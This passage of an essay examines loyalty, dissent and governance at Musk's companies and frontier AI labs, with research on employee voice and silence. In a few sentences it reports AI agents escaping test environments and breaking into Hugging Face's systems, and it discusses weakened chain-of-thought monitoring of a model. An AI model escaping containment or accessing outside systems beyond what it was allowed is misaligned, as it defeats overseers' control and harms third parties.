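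Money may have made it easier for the co-founders to leave. SpaceX bought xAI in February in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, so a researcher with a large stake no longer needed the salary. Musk explained that xAI "was not built right first time around" and needed rebuilding "from the foundations up" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). That suggests he may have been dissatisfied with some of the co-founders' work. If so, he was selecting for competence as he judged it.

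Whatever the reasons, xAI lost the colleagues best placed to disagree with Musk. A co-founder has a reputation outside the company and some standing inside it, so they can question a decision with less risk than a recently hired engineer. New managers who owe their positions to Musk may be just as skilled, but they start with less independence.

A former xAI engineer claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. This is only one side's account so far, but if he is right, xAI dismissed an employee for raising the kind of concerns that might check a leader.

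### People who came for the engineering

Musk's commitment to long hours can lose him support as well as attract it. At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Altman testified that Musk's departure from its board in 2018 had raised the morale of employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach, according to Ruwitch's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that other witnesses described Musk as hot-tempered and technically ill-equipped to oversee AI development.

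Altman was defending himself against Musk in that case, so his account of what employees felt eight years earlier deserves caution. But it is plausible, because so many of Twitter's staff refused similar terms in 2022. It also fits the theory of selection. Unlike people who apply to SpaceX, who know what to expect, OpenAI's researchers had never chosen to work under Musk. They had joined a nonprofit laboratory that he did not manage from day to day.

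Many of those applicants want to build rockets. Surveys of American engineering students by the research firm Universum have repeatedly ranked SpaceX and Tesla among the most attractive employers, and few other companies let young engineers work on reusable rockets. Someone who works 70 hours a week on one may care about reaching Mars, learning from good colleagues or the value of their shares. A company that demands such hours will keep people who care intensely about something, but it is impossible to tell from the hours what that is.

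An engineer committed to building rockets might follow another leader who offered better ones. But as long as Musk is the only person who offers that work, the engineer will support him, and a board would see little difference between this support and personal loyalty.

### Musk's votes and Tesla's board

OpenAI's employees could get Altman back by frightening the directors, who had the power to reinstate him. SpaceX's staff could not remove Musk this way even if nearly all of them wanted to. Musk holds 85.1 percent of the votes, according to Axios, because his Class B shares carry extra votes. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document filed to prepare for selling shares to the public in 2026, says that these shares alone let him elect a majority of the directors.

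SpaceX also protects its founder from dismissal more than most founder-led firms do. Founders with extra votes can usually replace directors who displease them, but the board still has formal authority to dismiss the chief executive (Deccan Chronicle). At SpaceX, only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Critical investors wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that, "as a mathematical matter", he can lose his job only by voting against himself.

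Employees could still hurt SpaceX by leaving, and Musk might change a policy to keep them, as he did at Twitter. But the threat of leaving works only if it persuades him, because no one else can give them what they want. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (2026) notes that he can still spend as much time as he likes on other things. While running Tesla, he spent time on buying Twitter and later on leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. LaBrot objected to the political work, among other things.

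Tesla's board has more formal power over Musk. *Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX* puts his share of Tesla's votes at only about 20 percent, so the directors could dismiss him and the other shareholders could support them. It is doubtful that the directors would listen to employees who wanted him dismissed. In 2024 the Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick cancelled Musk's 2018 pay package because she found that the board had not been independent of him and that the shareholders who approved the package had been poorly informed.

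The Delaware Supreme Court reversed her decision in December 2025 because it found cancelling the whole package excessive. That reason does not concern the directors' independence, so the reversal gives employees little reason to trust the directors more. Tesla signed an agreement in April 2026 to carry out the award. On 16 June Musk exercised options on almost 304 million shares at $23.34 each, when the market price was $404.66. *Elon Musk incassa 115 miliardi di dollari da Tesla* (2026) calculates his paper gain at about $115.9 billion. He cannot sell the shares for several years, and Tesla cancelled a temporary award of 96 million shares that it had granted him in case he lost the appeal.

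In November 2025, Tesla shareholders approved a larger pay package for Musk, with more than 75 percent of votes in favor. It could give him up to about 12 percent of Tesla's stock if the company reaches a value of $8.5 trillion and meets other targets. That would bring his stake close to 30 percent, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk's $1 Trillion Pay Package Requires Tesla Stock to Grow Roughly Sixfold*. Musk said he wanted the voting power more than the money because he did not trust anyone else to control Tesla's future "robot army".

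Before that vote, Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders that Musk might leave if they rejected the plan. His possible exit put pressure on shareholders, and the staff had no comparable influence. Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted against the plan partly because Tesla had done too little to reduce its dependence on one person. Selecting staff for loyalty could make that dependence worse, since a board looking for an internal successor needs executives who are willing to think about running the company without Musk.

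### Why a leader might prefer a less able subordinate

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, offers a theory of this kind of selection, in which a ruler needs an adviser to deal with possible plotters. A competent adviser is better at telling strong plotters from weak ones, but also better at judging when betraying the ruler would succeed.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an adviser's competence can endanger a ruler. Suppose half of all plotters are strong enough to win if the adviser helps them, and the other half always fail. Staying loyal is worth 4 to the adviser, joining a plot that succeeds is worth 10, and joining one that fails is worth −10. An incompetent adviser cannot tell the plotters apart, so joining is worth (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 10) = 0 on average. That is less than 4, so he stays loyal. A competent adviser joins the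 strong plotters, who then win, and reports the weak ones, who would have failed anyway.

The ruler therefore has a reason to appoint the less able adviser, even if both feel equally attached to him. Egorov and Sonin concluded that weak and vulnerable rulers have the most reason to give up competence in their advisers. If the theory applies to companies, Musk should be more willing to tolerate able and independent executives at SpaceX, where nobody can remove him, than at Tesla, where the directors could. But SpaceX's executives can also do less to restrain him if they disagree, because his position is secure.

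The comparison with companies is loose. Egorov and Sonin wrote about rulers who may execute a failed plotter, while a chief executive can only dismiss one. A dismissed executive can also take a good job at a competitor, which makes disloyalty less risky. And a technology company that fills its senior posts with mediocre engineers will soon have worse products, whereas a dictator may survive for decades with a badly run economy.

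### Research on subordinates whom the chief executive appointed

In *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (2013), Augustin Landier and three co-authors scored American listed companies by the share of top executives, excluding the chief executive, who had joined before the current chief executive took office. The researchers counted these executives as independent because they did not owe the chief executive their jobs. Companies with lower scores were less profitable, and their shareholders earned lower returns after large acquisitions. Both patterns remained when the researchers controlled for board independence and other common measures of governance.

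They suggested that independent executives discipline the chief executive even though they work for him. For example, a chief executive who wants to buy a competitor may have to convince a finance director who remembers how the last acquisition went. But the results don't prove that independent executives cause better performance. The poor performance may come first, as when a company in trouble hires an outsider who replaces the senior team. Executives who expect bad results may also leave early.

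*CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (2015), by Vikramaditya Khanna, Han Kim and Yao Lu, found that companies were more likely to commit fraud, and less likely to be caught, when a larger share of their top executives and directors had received their posts during the chief executive's tenure. Ties from a shared school, past employer or social club had no significant effect. If that is right, owing one's position to the chief executive matters more for fraud than having known him for years.

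Fraud is difficult to study because researchers see only the cases that come to light. Suppose 4 percent of one group of companies commit fraud and half of those are caught, while 8 percent of another group commit fraud and a quarter are caught. Researchers would see a fraud rate of 2 percent in both groups, although the true rate is twice as high in the second. Khanna and his co-authors used a statistical model that estimates the chance of committing fraud separately from the chance of being caught. The estimates depend on assumptions about which factors affect each chance. A dishonest chief executive may also deliberately appoint people who will help, so the appointments may result from the dishonesty rather than cause it.

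Both studies measure appointment, which is only a rough sign of loyalty. An appointee may be grateful to the chief executive, share his opinions or fear losing the job. The studies also cover only a handful of people at the top of each company, so they provide no direct evidence about thousands of engineers.

Their measures are hardest to use at companies whose founder never left. Musk has led SpaceX since he founded it in 2002, so no executive there can have joined before him. That would also be true of a founder who welcomed criticism. Twitter is the exception among his companies because he inherited its management. Every senior executive was independent of him under Landier and his co-authors' definition on the day he took over, and he dismissed the most senior ones that night.

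## Mission and dissent inside frontier AI companies

An engineer at SpaceX may support Musk because no other company offers the chance to work on the same rockets. Employees at frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI systems, often have another reason to protect their employer. They think the technology could be extremely dangerous and that a competitor would handle it worse. This race argument can make loyalty to the company feel like a duty to the public. But other employees with the same fears have resigned, signed public letters or objected to their leaders' actions.

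### The race argument, premise by premise

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever our company does.
2. Our company is more careful than its rivals.
3. Anything that weakens our company moves power to those rivals.
4. So employees should avoid harming the company.

Anthropic made most of this argument itself in the constitution it issued for its Claude models in January 2026, which described the company's work as a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, it argued, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others who care less. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, described the same belief more critically. In his resignation post, quoted in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* (2026), he wrote that people there understand the risks but think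 nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to build the technology themselves.

OpenAI has stated the first premise more clearly than the second. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI wrote that AI was catching up with human abilities ever faster and that it saw "no reason why those advancements will stop in the near future". In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) promises to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". OpenAI is claiming good intentions there, but it does not compare itself with anyone else.

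Employees have also stated the third premise and acted on the conclusion. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries by default have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down" (*OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, The Indian Express). Coxon said researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

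The first premise is plausible if it means that someone will eventually build powerful AI. But the argument needs the stronger claim that the technology will arrive about as soon and be about as dangerous whatever any one company does. Each company treats its rivals' speed as fixed, although its own speed is part of the reason they hurry. The premise would be false if the companies agreed to slow down together and governments could enforce the agreement.

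The second premise cannot be true at every company, since OpenAI and Anthropic cannot each be more careful than the other. Employees also see their own company's precautions directly but learn about their rivals' mostly from news and gossip. Coxon told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China". A company can also be more careful than all its rivals and still be dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also reported AI systems getting out of supposedly isolated tests this year, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

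The third premise depends on which rival gains. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that OpenAI is trying to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Customers and researchers who leave OpenAI may well go to Anthropic, which has the better reputation for caution. If that reputation is deserved, an OpenAI employee who weakens the company moves some power to a safer one. The premise is stronger at Anthropic, because OpenAI is the most obvious company to gain if Anthropic weakens.

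Anyone with shares in one of these companies also has a financial reason to believe all three premises. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, which strengthens that reason. One way to distinguish belief in the mission from financial interest is to ask whether an employee still accepts the argument when it favours a competitor. Coxon did at least once, when he left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. OpenAI set itself a similar test in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

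### When the leader is the danger

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow for every kind of harm to the company. Let *p* be the chance that the company stays ahead, *r* the risk of a catastrophe if it does, and *R* the risk if a rival gets ahead. The overall risk is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*R*. Suppose a staff protest makes the company safer, reducing *r* by *g*, but also makes it less likely to stay ahead, reducing *p* by *c*. The protest lowers the overall risk only if (*p* − *c*)*g* is greater than *c*(*R* − *r*).

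The argument can succeed for a product decision, as in this example with invented numbers. A company has a 40 percent chance of staying ahead, and the risk is 10 percent if it does and 15 percent if it doesn't, so the overall risk is 13 percent. Staff refuse to release a product until the company has tested it for another six months. The tests reduce the risk if the company stays ahead to 9.5 percent, but the delay reduces its chance of staying ahead to 30 percent. Overall risk rises to 13.35 percent, so the employees would have done better to allow the release.

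Now suppose the chief executive deceives the board and ignores its safety decisions, so that the risk with this person in charge is 20 percent and the overall risk is 17 percent. If removing the chief executive brings *r* back to 10 percent and reduces the company's lead by the same ten points, the overall risk falls to 13.5 percent. If the company collapsed and a rival took its place, the risk would be 15 percent, still lower than with the chief executive in charge. In a case like this, Helen Toner could have been right that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission.

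The race argument holds that a careful company should keep building AI because less careful rivals would otherwise take the lead. It fails here because the company now poses more risk than its rivals. Employees cannot assume that their company is the careful one when the dispute is about whether its leader can be trusted, and much of their evidence for its carefulness may consist of that leader's assurances. A company can withdraw a bad product, but a leader who survives a challenge can drive out the challengers and use the race argument again the following year.

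But nobody can measure these risks, and employees who wrongly conclude that their leader is dangerous could wreck a company that was safer than its rivals. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, which he calls a personal view. Staff who accept his figure still don't know how much of that risk depends on who runs Anthropic.

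### Leaving OpenAI to start Anthropic

The mission can also be a reason to leave. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with several former colleagues. They wanted to build AI more carefully, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. Amodei later told Lex Fridman that he had wanted a company to develop AI cautiously and honestly, in a way that built trust. He thought it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and advised people with a different vision to leave with colleagues they trusted.

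This is the founders' own account of why they left, and it also advertises their company, but it fits what later critics of OpenAI said. Fortune (2024) reported that when Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Leike then joined Anthropic. Money doesn't explain the founders' departure very well, because they gave up senior posts at a leading laboratory for a company without a product. Their shares have since made them billionaires, so they now have much more to lose by doubting the race argument than they did in 2020.

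Their exit had the cost Hirschman described, because OpenAI lost some of its most demanding critics three years before its directors tried to remove Altman. The exit also created a competitor that later dissenters could join, but that gave everyone at OpenAI another reason to hurry. In his resignation post, Coxon called joining the race from a private company an arrogant gamble. He thought that trying to get ahead in order to make AI safe required extraordinary confidence that there was no better path.

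### *Pacing the Frontier*

An employee who accepts the race argument can still try to change the conditions that make it persuasive. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could make the technology advance faster than people could understand or control. Because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing them all down.

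An early copy of the letter lists 1,171 signatories, and the total later reached 1,386. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who helped popularize the word "pacing", guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier companies, according to thezvi. If she is right, these companies employ about 14,000 to 17,000 people.

However, the number of signatures is a poor measure of opposition to any leader. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reports that Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) includes supportive statements from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that Meta declined to comment. An employee of OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore have signed out of fear of the technology, to support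 the company's position, or because their boss had signed.

The signatories also asked very little of their employers. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development later and did not call for a slowdown now. They did not threaten to resign, unlike the OpenAI staff who signed the 2023 letter. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, thought the letter would help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. That may be its main value to a worried employee, since someone with a high threshold, in Granovetter's sense, could now count the colleagues who had signed.

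A June 2024 letter is a better measure of how many people will criticize their own employer. It called on AI companies not to retaliate against staff who raised risks in public, and to stop using agreements that barred criticism. Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, counted 13 signatories, only four of whom still worked at OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because the companies were smaller then and the organizers may not have sought many names, but it suggests that people sign much more readily when executives agree with the request.

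### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

OpenAI's staff confronted one of their leaders more directly in a dispute over politics. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, according to Gizmodo. The group is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. It opposes regulations that it thinks would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and it spent millions against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. It said the Brockmans would give another $25 million in 2026.

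According to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, Brockman had said that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission. Many employees disagreed, and some saw the money as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May 2026, staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's connection to the committee Leading the Future, an employee told Transformer (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*).

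On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, that OpenAI did not direct the committee's activities, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Some of the critics were pleased. Jason Wolfe, a safety researcher who disliked much of what he had heard about the committee, said he was happy with the statement. Jain noted that employees could now show it to congressional staff.

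Outsiders had reasons to be less satisfied. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, and the head of an affiliated group had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money. According to Obsolete, an AI policy strategist in Washington warned OpenAI employees that congressional offices assumed OpenAI wanted whatever the committee wanted. Employees who identified with OpenAI may have accepted a reassurance that did not convince people in Congress.

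About ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" that the committee had "become so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". The message became public only at the end of September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Garrison Lovely then published leaked internal messages in Semafor, in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. Staff had warned that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (Emarat Al Youm, 2026), which relays Lovely's reporting.

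This warning used the race argument against a leader. If OpenAI's lead depends on its researchers, a president who makes them want to leave weakens the company. Staff could therefore object to Brockman's politics without seeming disloyal.

"Forced" is probably too strong, though. Brockman said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the committee's spending decisions, so he had doubts of his own. The second donation was due by the end of March and had not arrived, so he was already hesitating before the meeting with Lehane. Journalists had also embarrassed the committee that spring by reporting that an affiliated group was paying influencers to warn about Chinese AI. The Guardrails Alliance, the other main source for the claim that pressure changed his mind, is a rival super PAC with an interest in claiming a victory.

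However, staff may have complained privately long before May, and Brockman's message shows that their feelings mattered to him. The payment was already late, and their anger most likely led him to cancel it. But he did not have to disown the first $25 million, and his words "at this time" left him free to give again. Leading the Future has also received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and in October Reuters reported that it was spending on at least 48 congressional races. Some of OpenAI's staff backed the other side, and in July they pledged over $200,000 between them to the Guardrails Alliance. That is less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans gave, but it is good evidence of sincerity because the money is their own.

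### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". X counted more than 115 million views of his post within two days.

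He resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave up shares that would have vested after six, so it is hard to explain his resignation by money. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might gain value from Anthropic's embarrassment, but he criticized OpenAI at least as sharply, writing that many people there had not deeply absorbed the risks. His complaint about Anthropic was mostly a prediction that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

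Hubinger replied publicly the next day that Coxon was right about the danger. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. The two men largely agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether to stay, so belief in a mission does not determine whether someone should leave. Each choice has an advantage, since Hubinger can still influence Anthropic's research and Coxon can speak without considering the effect on the company.

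Others have since left for similar reasons. According to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already advancing too fast. Thezvi also claims that current employees, especially at Anthropic, are discouraged from discussing extinction risk in public, mostly by cultural pressure. Hubinger's reply shows that a senior person there can discuss it publicly, but a junior colleague might expect a different reception.

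### OpenAI's three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had warned that people were losing the ability to monitor AI models by reading their chain of thought, the notes a model writes while working through a problem. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI had acknowledged "a substantial decrease" in how well this monitoring worked for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shared the worry but denied that Astra's design was a drastic change.

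The dispute began with a leak on 1 September, when a news site reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected that employees had given details to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times article carrying Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to him. OpenAI dismissed them a week later. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and the researchers deny ever sharing any outside the company.

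| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He used unapproved channels to communicate with METR, a nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face attack | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | OpenAI had allowed him to talk to Greenblatt, and he had removed company secrets from what he shared |
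| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had asked for her old access to end, opened the message by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI maintains that all three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company says that they violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes OpenAI's claim of a "pattern of misconduct". But a spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

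Like OpenAI, Anthropic guards its designs. When it agreed later that month to give METR's staff access much like its own employees have, it excluded model architectures because it thought they were likely to leak. The race argument gives both companies a reason for this secrecy, and the secrecy makes it risky for safety researchers to tell outsiders exactly what worries them. The three may have broken a reasonable rule, or OpenAI may have been too quick to suspect the people who talked to outsiders most.

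The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little in public, as its directors did in 2023. But it could have told the three researchers privately which information it meant, since by its own account they already had it.

This time there was no staff revolt. thezvi noted that current OpenAI employees had not commented publicly, while several former employees criticized the company. Pamela Mishkin, a former employee, warned OpenAI staff that they could lose their jobs at any moment. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is hardly a neutral witness, and some who kept quiet may have believed OpenAI or been waiting for more facts. But employees who believed the three had little to gain by defending them publicly, whereas in 2023 most of the executives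 had joined the campaign for Altman.

In an open letter a week after their dismissal, the three asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, bring in outside safety auditors as promised, and set clear rules for how employees may talk to them. A research leader replied in a staff memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. OpenAI later announced that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Outside auditors depend on employees to tell them where to look, and Wang worried that her former colleagues would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

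## What research finds about loyalty, silence and speaking up

Loyalty, fear and lack of information could each explain why OpenAI's staff said so little in public about the three dismissals of October 2026. For decades researchers have studied the more general question of whether attachment to an employer makes people speak up or keep quiet. They have mostly asked nurses, restaurant managers and people answering online questionnaires, usually about ordinary problems at work. Their results conflict, partly because the studies count very different remarks as speaking up.

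### Whether attached employees speak up more

Hirschman expected loyal members to complain before they left. Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008), in *Quitting before leaving*, tested a version of this idea on 499 managers in the restaurant industry. They measured attachment as affective commitment (an emotional bond with the employer) and detachment as the intention to leave. Managers who intended to leave spoke up less, but strongly committed managers spoke up no more than weakly committed ones. Abusive superiors seemed to silence people by making them want to leave. Hirschman thought management would listen most to people who might leave, but in this survey those people spoke up less than others.

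Other research fits Hirschman's argument better. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found that employees who identified more strongly with their organization spoke up more. The two results don't strictly conflict. Someone can be fond of an employer without defining themselves by it, and an average over 40 studies can hide workplaces where identification makes no difference.

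Whether people who identify with their group speak up seems to depend on how they expect to be treated. Subrahmaniam Tangirala and Rangaraj Ramanujam surveyed 606 nurses in 30 work groups about how often they kept quiet about important problems. Nurses who identified more with their group, or were more committed to their profession, kept quiet less often, especially in groups whose members thought decisions followed fair procedures. Similarly, among engineers in 42 work groups at an Indian chemical company, those who identified with their group spoke up more, especially if the group believed that speaking up was safe and worthwhile.

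The nurses also kept quiet more when their supervisor had higher status, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2008). Tangirala warned that hospitals, which were giving nurse-supervisors more authority to improve patient safety, might hear less about safety problems as a result. The survey may understate the effect of status, because the nurses reported their own silence and those most afraid of their supervisor may also have been the least candid.

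In a second paper on nurses, *Exploring Nonlinearity in Employee Voice*, Tangirala and Ramanujam (2008) found that nurses spoke up more when they felt they had very little or a lot of control over their work than when they felt they had a moderate amount. People with little control may speak up out of frustration, and people with a lot may do so because they expect results. A company can therefore make its staff quieter by improving their position slightly, if the improvement removes their frustration without giving them real influence.

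McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, followed 136 restaurants over two periods. Restaurants where staff spoke up more had fewer departures if managers were able and willing to change things, and more departures if managers were not. A leader who lets staff speak and then ignores them may lose the ones who spoke, as happened at Alameda in 2018.

### Suggestions and objections

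Psychologists distinguish two kinds of employee voice. Promotive voice means suggesting improvements, such as a better product, and prohibitive voice means pointing out harmful practices or behaviour, such as a chief executive misleading the board. Only prohibitive voice does much to check a leader, and people appear to have different reasons for each. In 2012 Jian Liang, Crystal Farh and Jiing-Lih Farh published a study that surveyed 239 employees in China twice. A sense of obligation to improve things best predicted later suggestions, while psychological safety, the belief that one can speak without being punished, best predicted later objections.

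Loyal employees are likely to feel a strong obligation to their company, but loyalty alone does not make it safe to object. This may explain some of the findings that employees who identify with their company speak up more. Many surveys measure speaking up mainly by how often someone makes recommendations or offers ideas, so a company can score high even if nobody ever tells the leader to stop doing something.

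Employees also have reason to think objecting will hurt them. Across many studies, job performance tends to be better among people who make more suggestions and worse among those who raise more objections. Ethan Burris found evidence in 2012 that managers' reactions contribute to this pattern, though poor performers may also object more. In three studies, managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who supported it, and were less willing to back the challengers' ideas. The managers saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening.

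Suppose a founder plans to move important decisions to a committee of close allies. One employee suggests how to explain the change to the directors, and another points out that the directors will lose control over those decisions. The first employee will probably seem loyal because the suggestion helps the founder. The second may care more about the company, but the founder has an obvious motive not to believe this. A leader who welcomes remarks like the first can sincerely believe that staff speak freely, and survey results might support that belief.

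### How silence becomes shared

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that silence can become a property of a whole organization. Their theory starts with managers who fear criticism and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions to themselves and don't ask employees for feedback. Employees compare experiences and come to agree that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. New recruits can adopt this belief from colleagues without ever having tried to object.

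The 2000 paper reported no data, but three years later Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in a range of industries. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* summarizes their finding that silence about problems at work is very common. About 85 percent of the interviewees had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss, often because they feared being seen as negative or as troublemakers. The sample is small and the 85 percent counts anyone who felt this way even once, so the interviews are better evidence of why people keep quiet than of how often they do.

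Silence can also come from exhaustion. Burnout is more closely related to silence than to a lack of voice, although most of the evidence concerns only emotional exhaustion. At a company that expects 70-hour weeks, some of the people who never object may be tired rather than loyal or frightened.

### Breaking rules for the company

Besides keeping quiet for a leader, loyal employees can commit unethical pro-organizational behavior, as Caroline Ellison did with her false balance sheet. In two field studies reported in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) found that employees who identified more strongly with their organization did more of this, but only if they also believed strongly that they ought to return favours.

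According to BYU's *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, the researchers had expected employees' identification with their company to matter by itself and were surprised when it did not. This is important for a company with a generous founder, because staff who believe in the company may refuse to lie for it until they also feel they owe it something. But the data came from anonymous surveys taken at work, so they cannot show that gratitude caused anyone to misbehave.

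Later research has found that identification has a small average effect on unethical pro-organizational behavior. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, pooled 31 samples with 8,861 people and estimated a correlation of 0.188 between the two after correcting for measurement error. Squared, that means differences in identification account for about 3.5 percent of the variation in the behavior.

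A second meta-analysis, *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), suggests that people who break rules in ways that help their employer do so mainly for themselves. It tested whether this behavior goes with traits and attitudes that reflect concern for others, as expected if people mainly want to help their employer, or with self-interested ones. The data supported two of the eight predictions based on concern for others and seven of the eight based on self-interest. The average correlation was 0.09 for the first group and 0.33 for the second.

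These correlations are easier to compare when expressed as the proportion of employees above the median on one measure, such as identification, who are also above the median for unethical pro-organizational behavior. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve), this proportion is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation.

| What goes with unethical pro-organizational behavior | Correlation | Higher half also above the median | Lower half above the median |
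|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others, on average | 0.09 | 53% | 47% |
| Organizational identification | 0.19 | 56% | 44% |
| Self-interest, on average | 0.33 | 61% | 39% |

A board could not use any of these figures to identify employees who would lie for the company. Researchers also had to decide which traits counted as self-interested, and a different list might produce a smaller gap. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that staff who cover up for a leader do it out of devotion, since an employee who hides bad news may be protecting a bonus.

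Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) pooled 55 studies covering 18,074 people in *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance*. Their results give another reason to doubt that employees who break rules for their company are simply devoted to it. These employees were more likely to do extra work for the company (a correlation of 0.226), but also more likely to harm it (0.232) and to report negative attitudes such as burnout or wanting to leave (0.242). They performed no better at their jobs. Some may break rules no matter who benefits. Others may start by breaking them for the company and later resent what they have done, which would make them poor long-term protectors of a leader.

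### Loyalty to the boss

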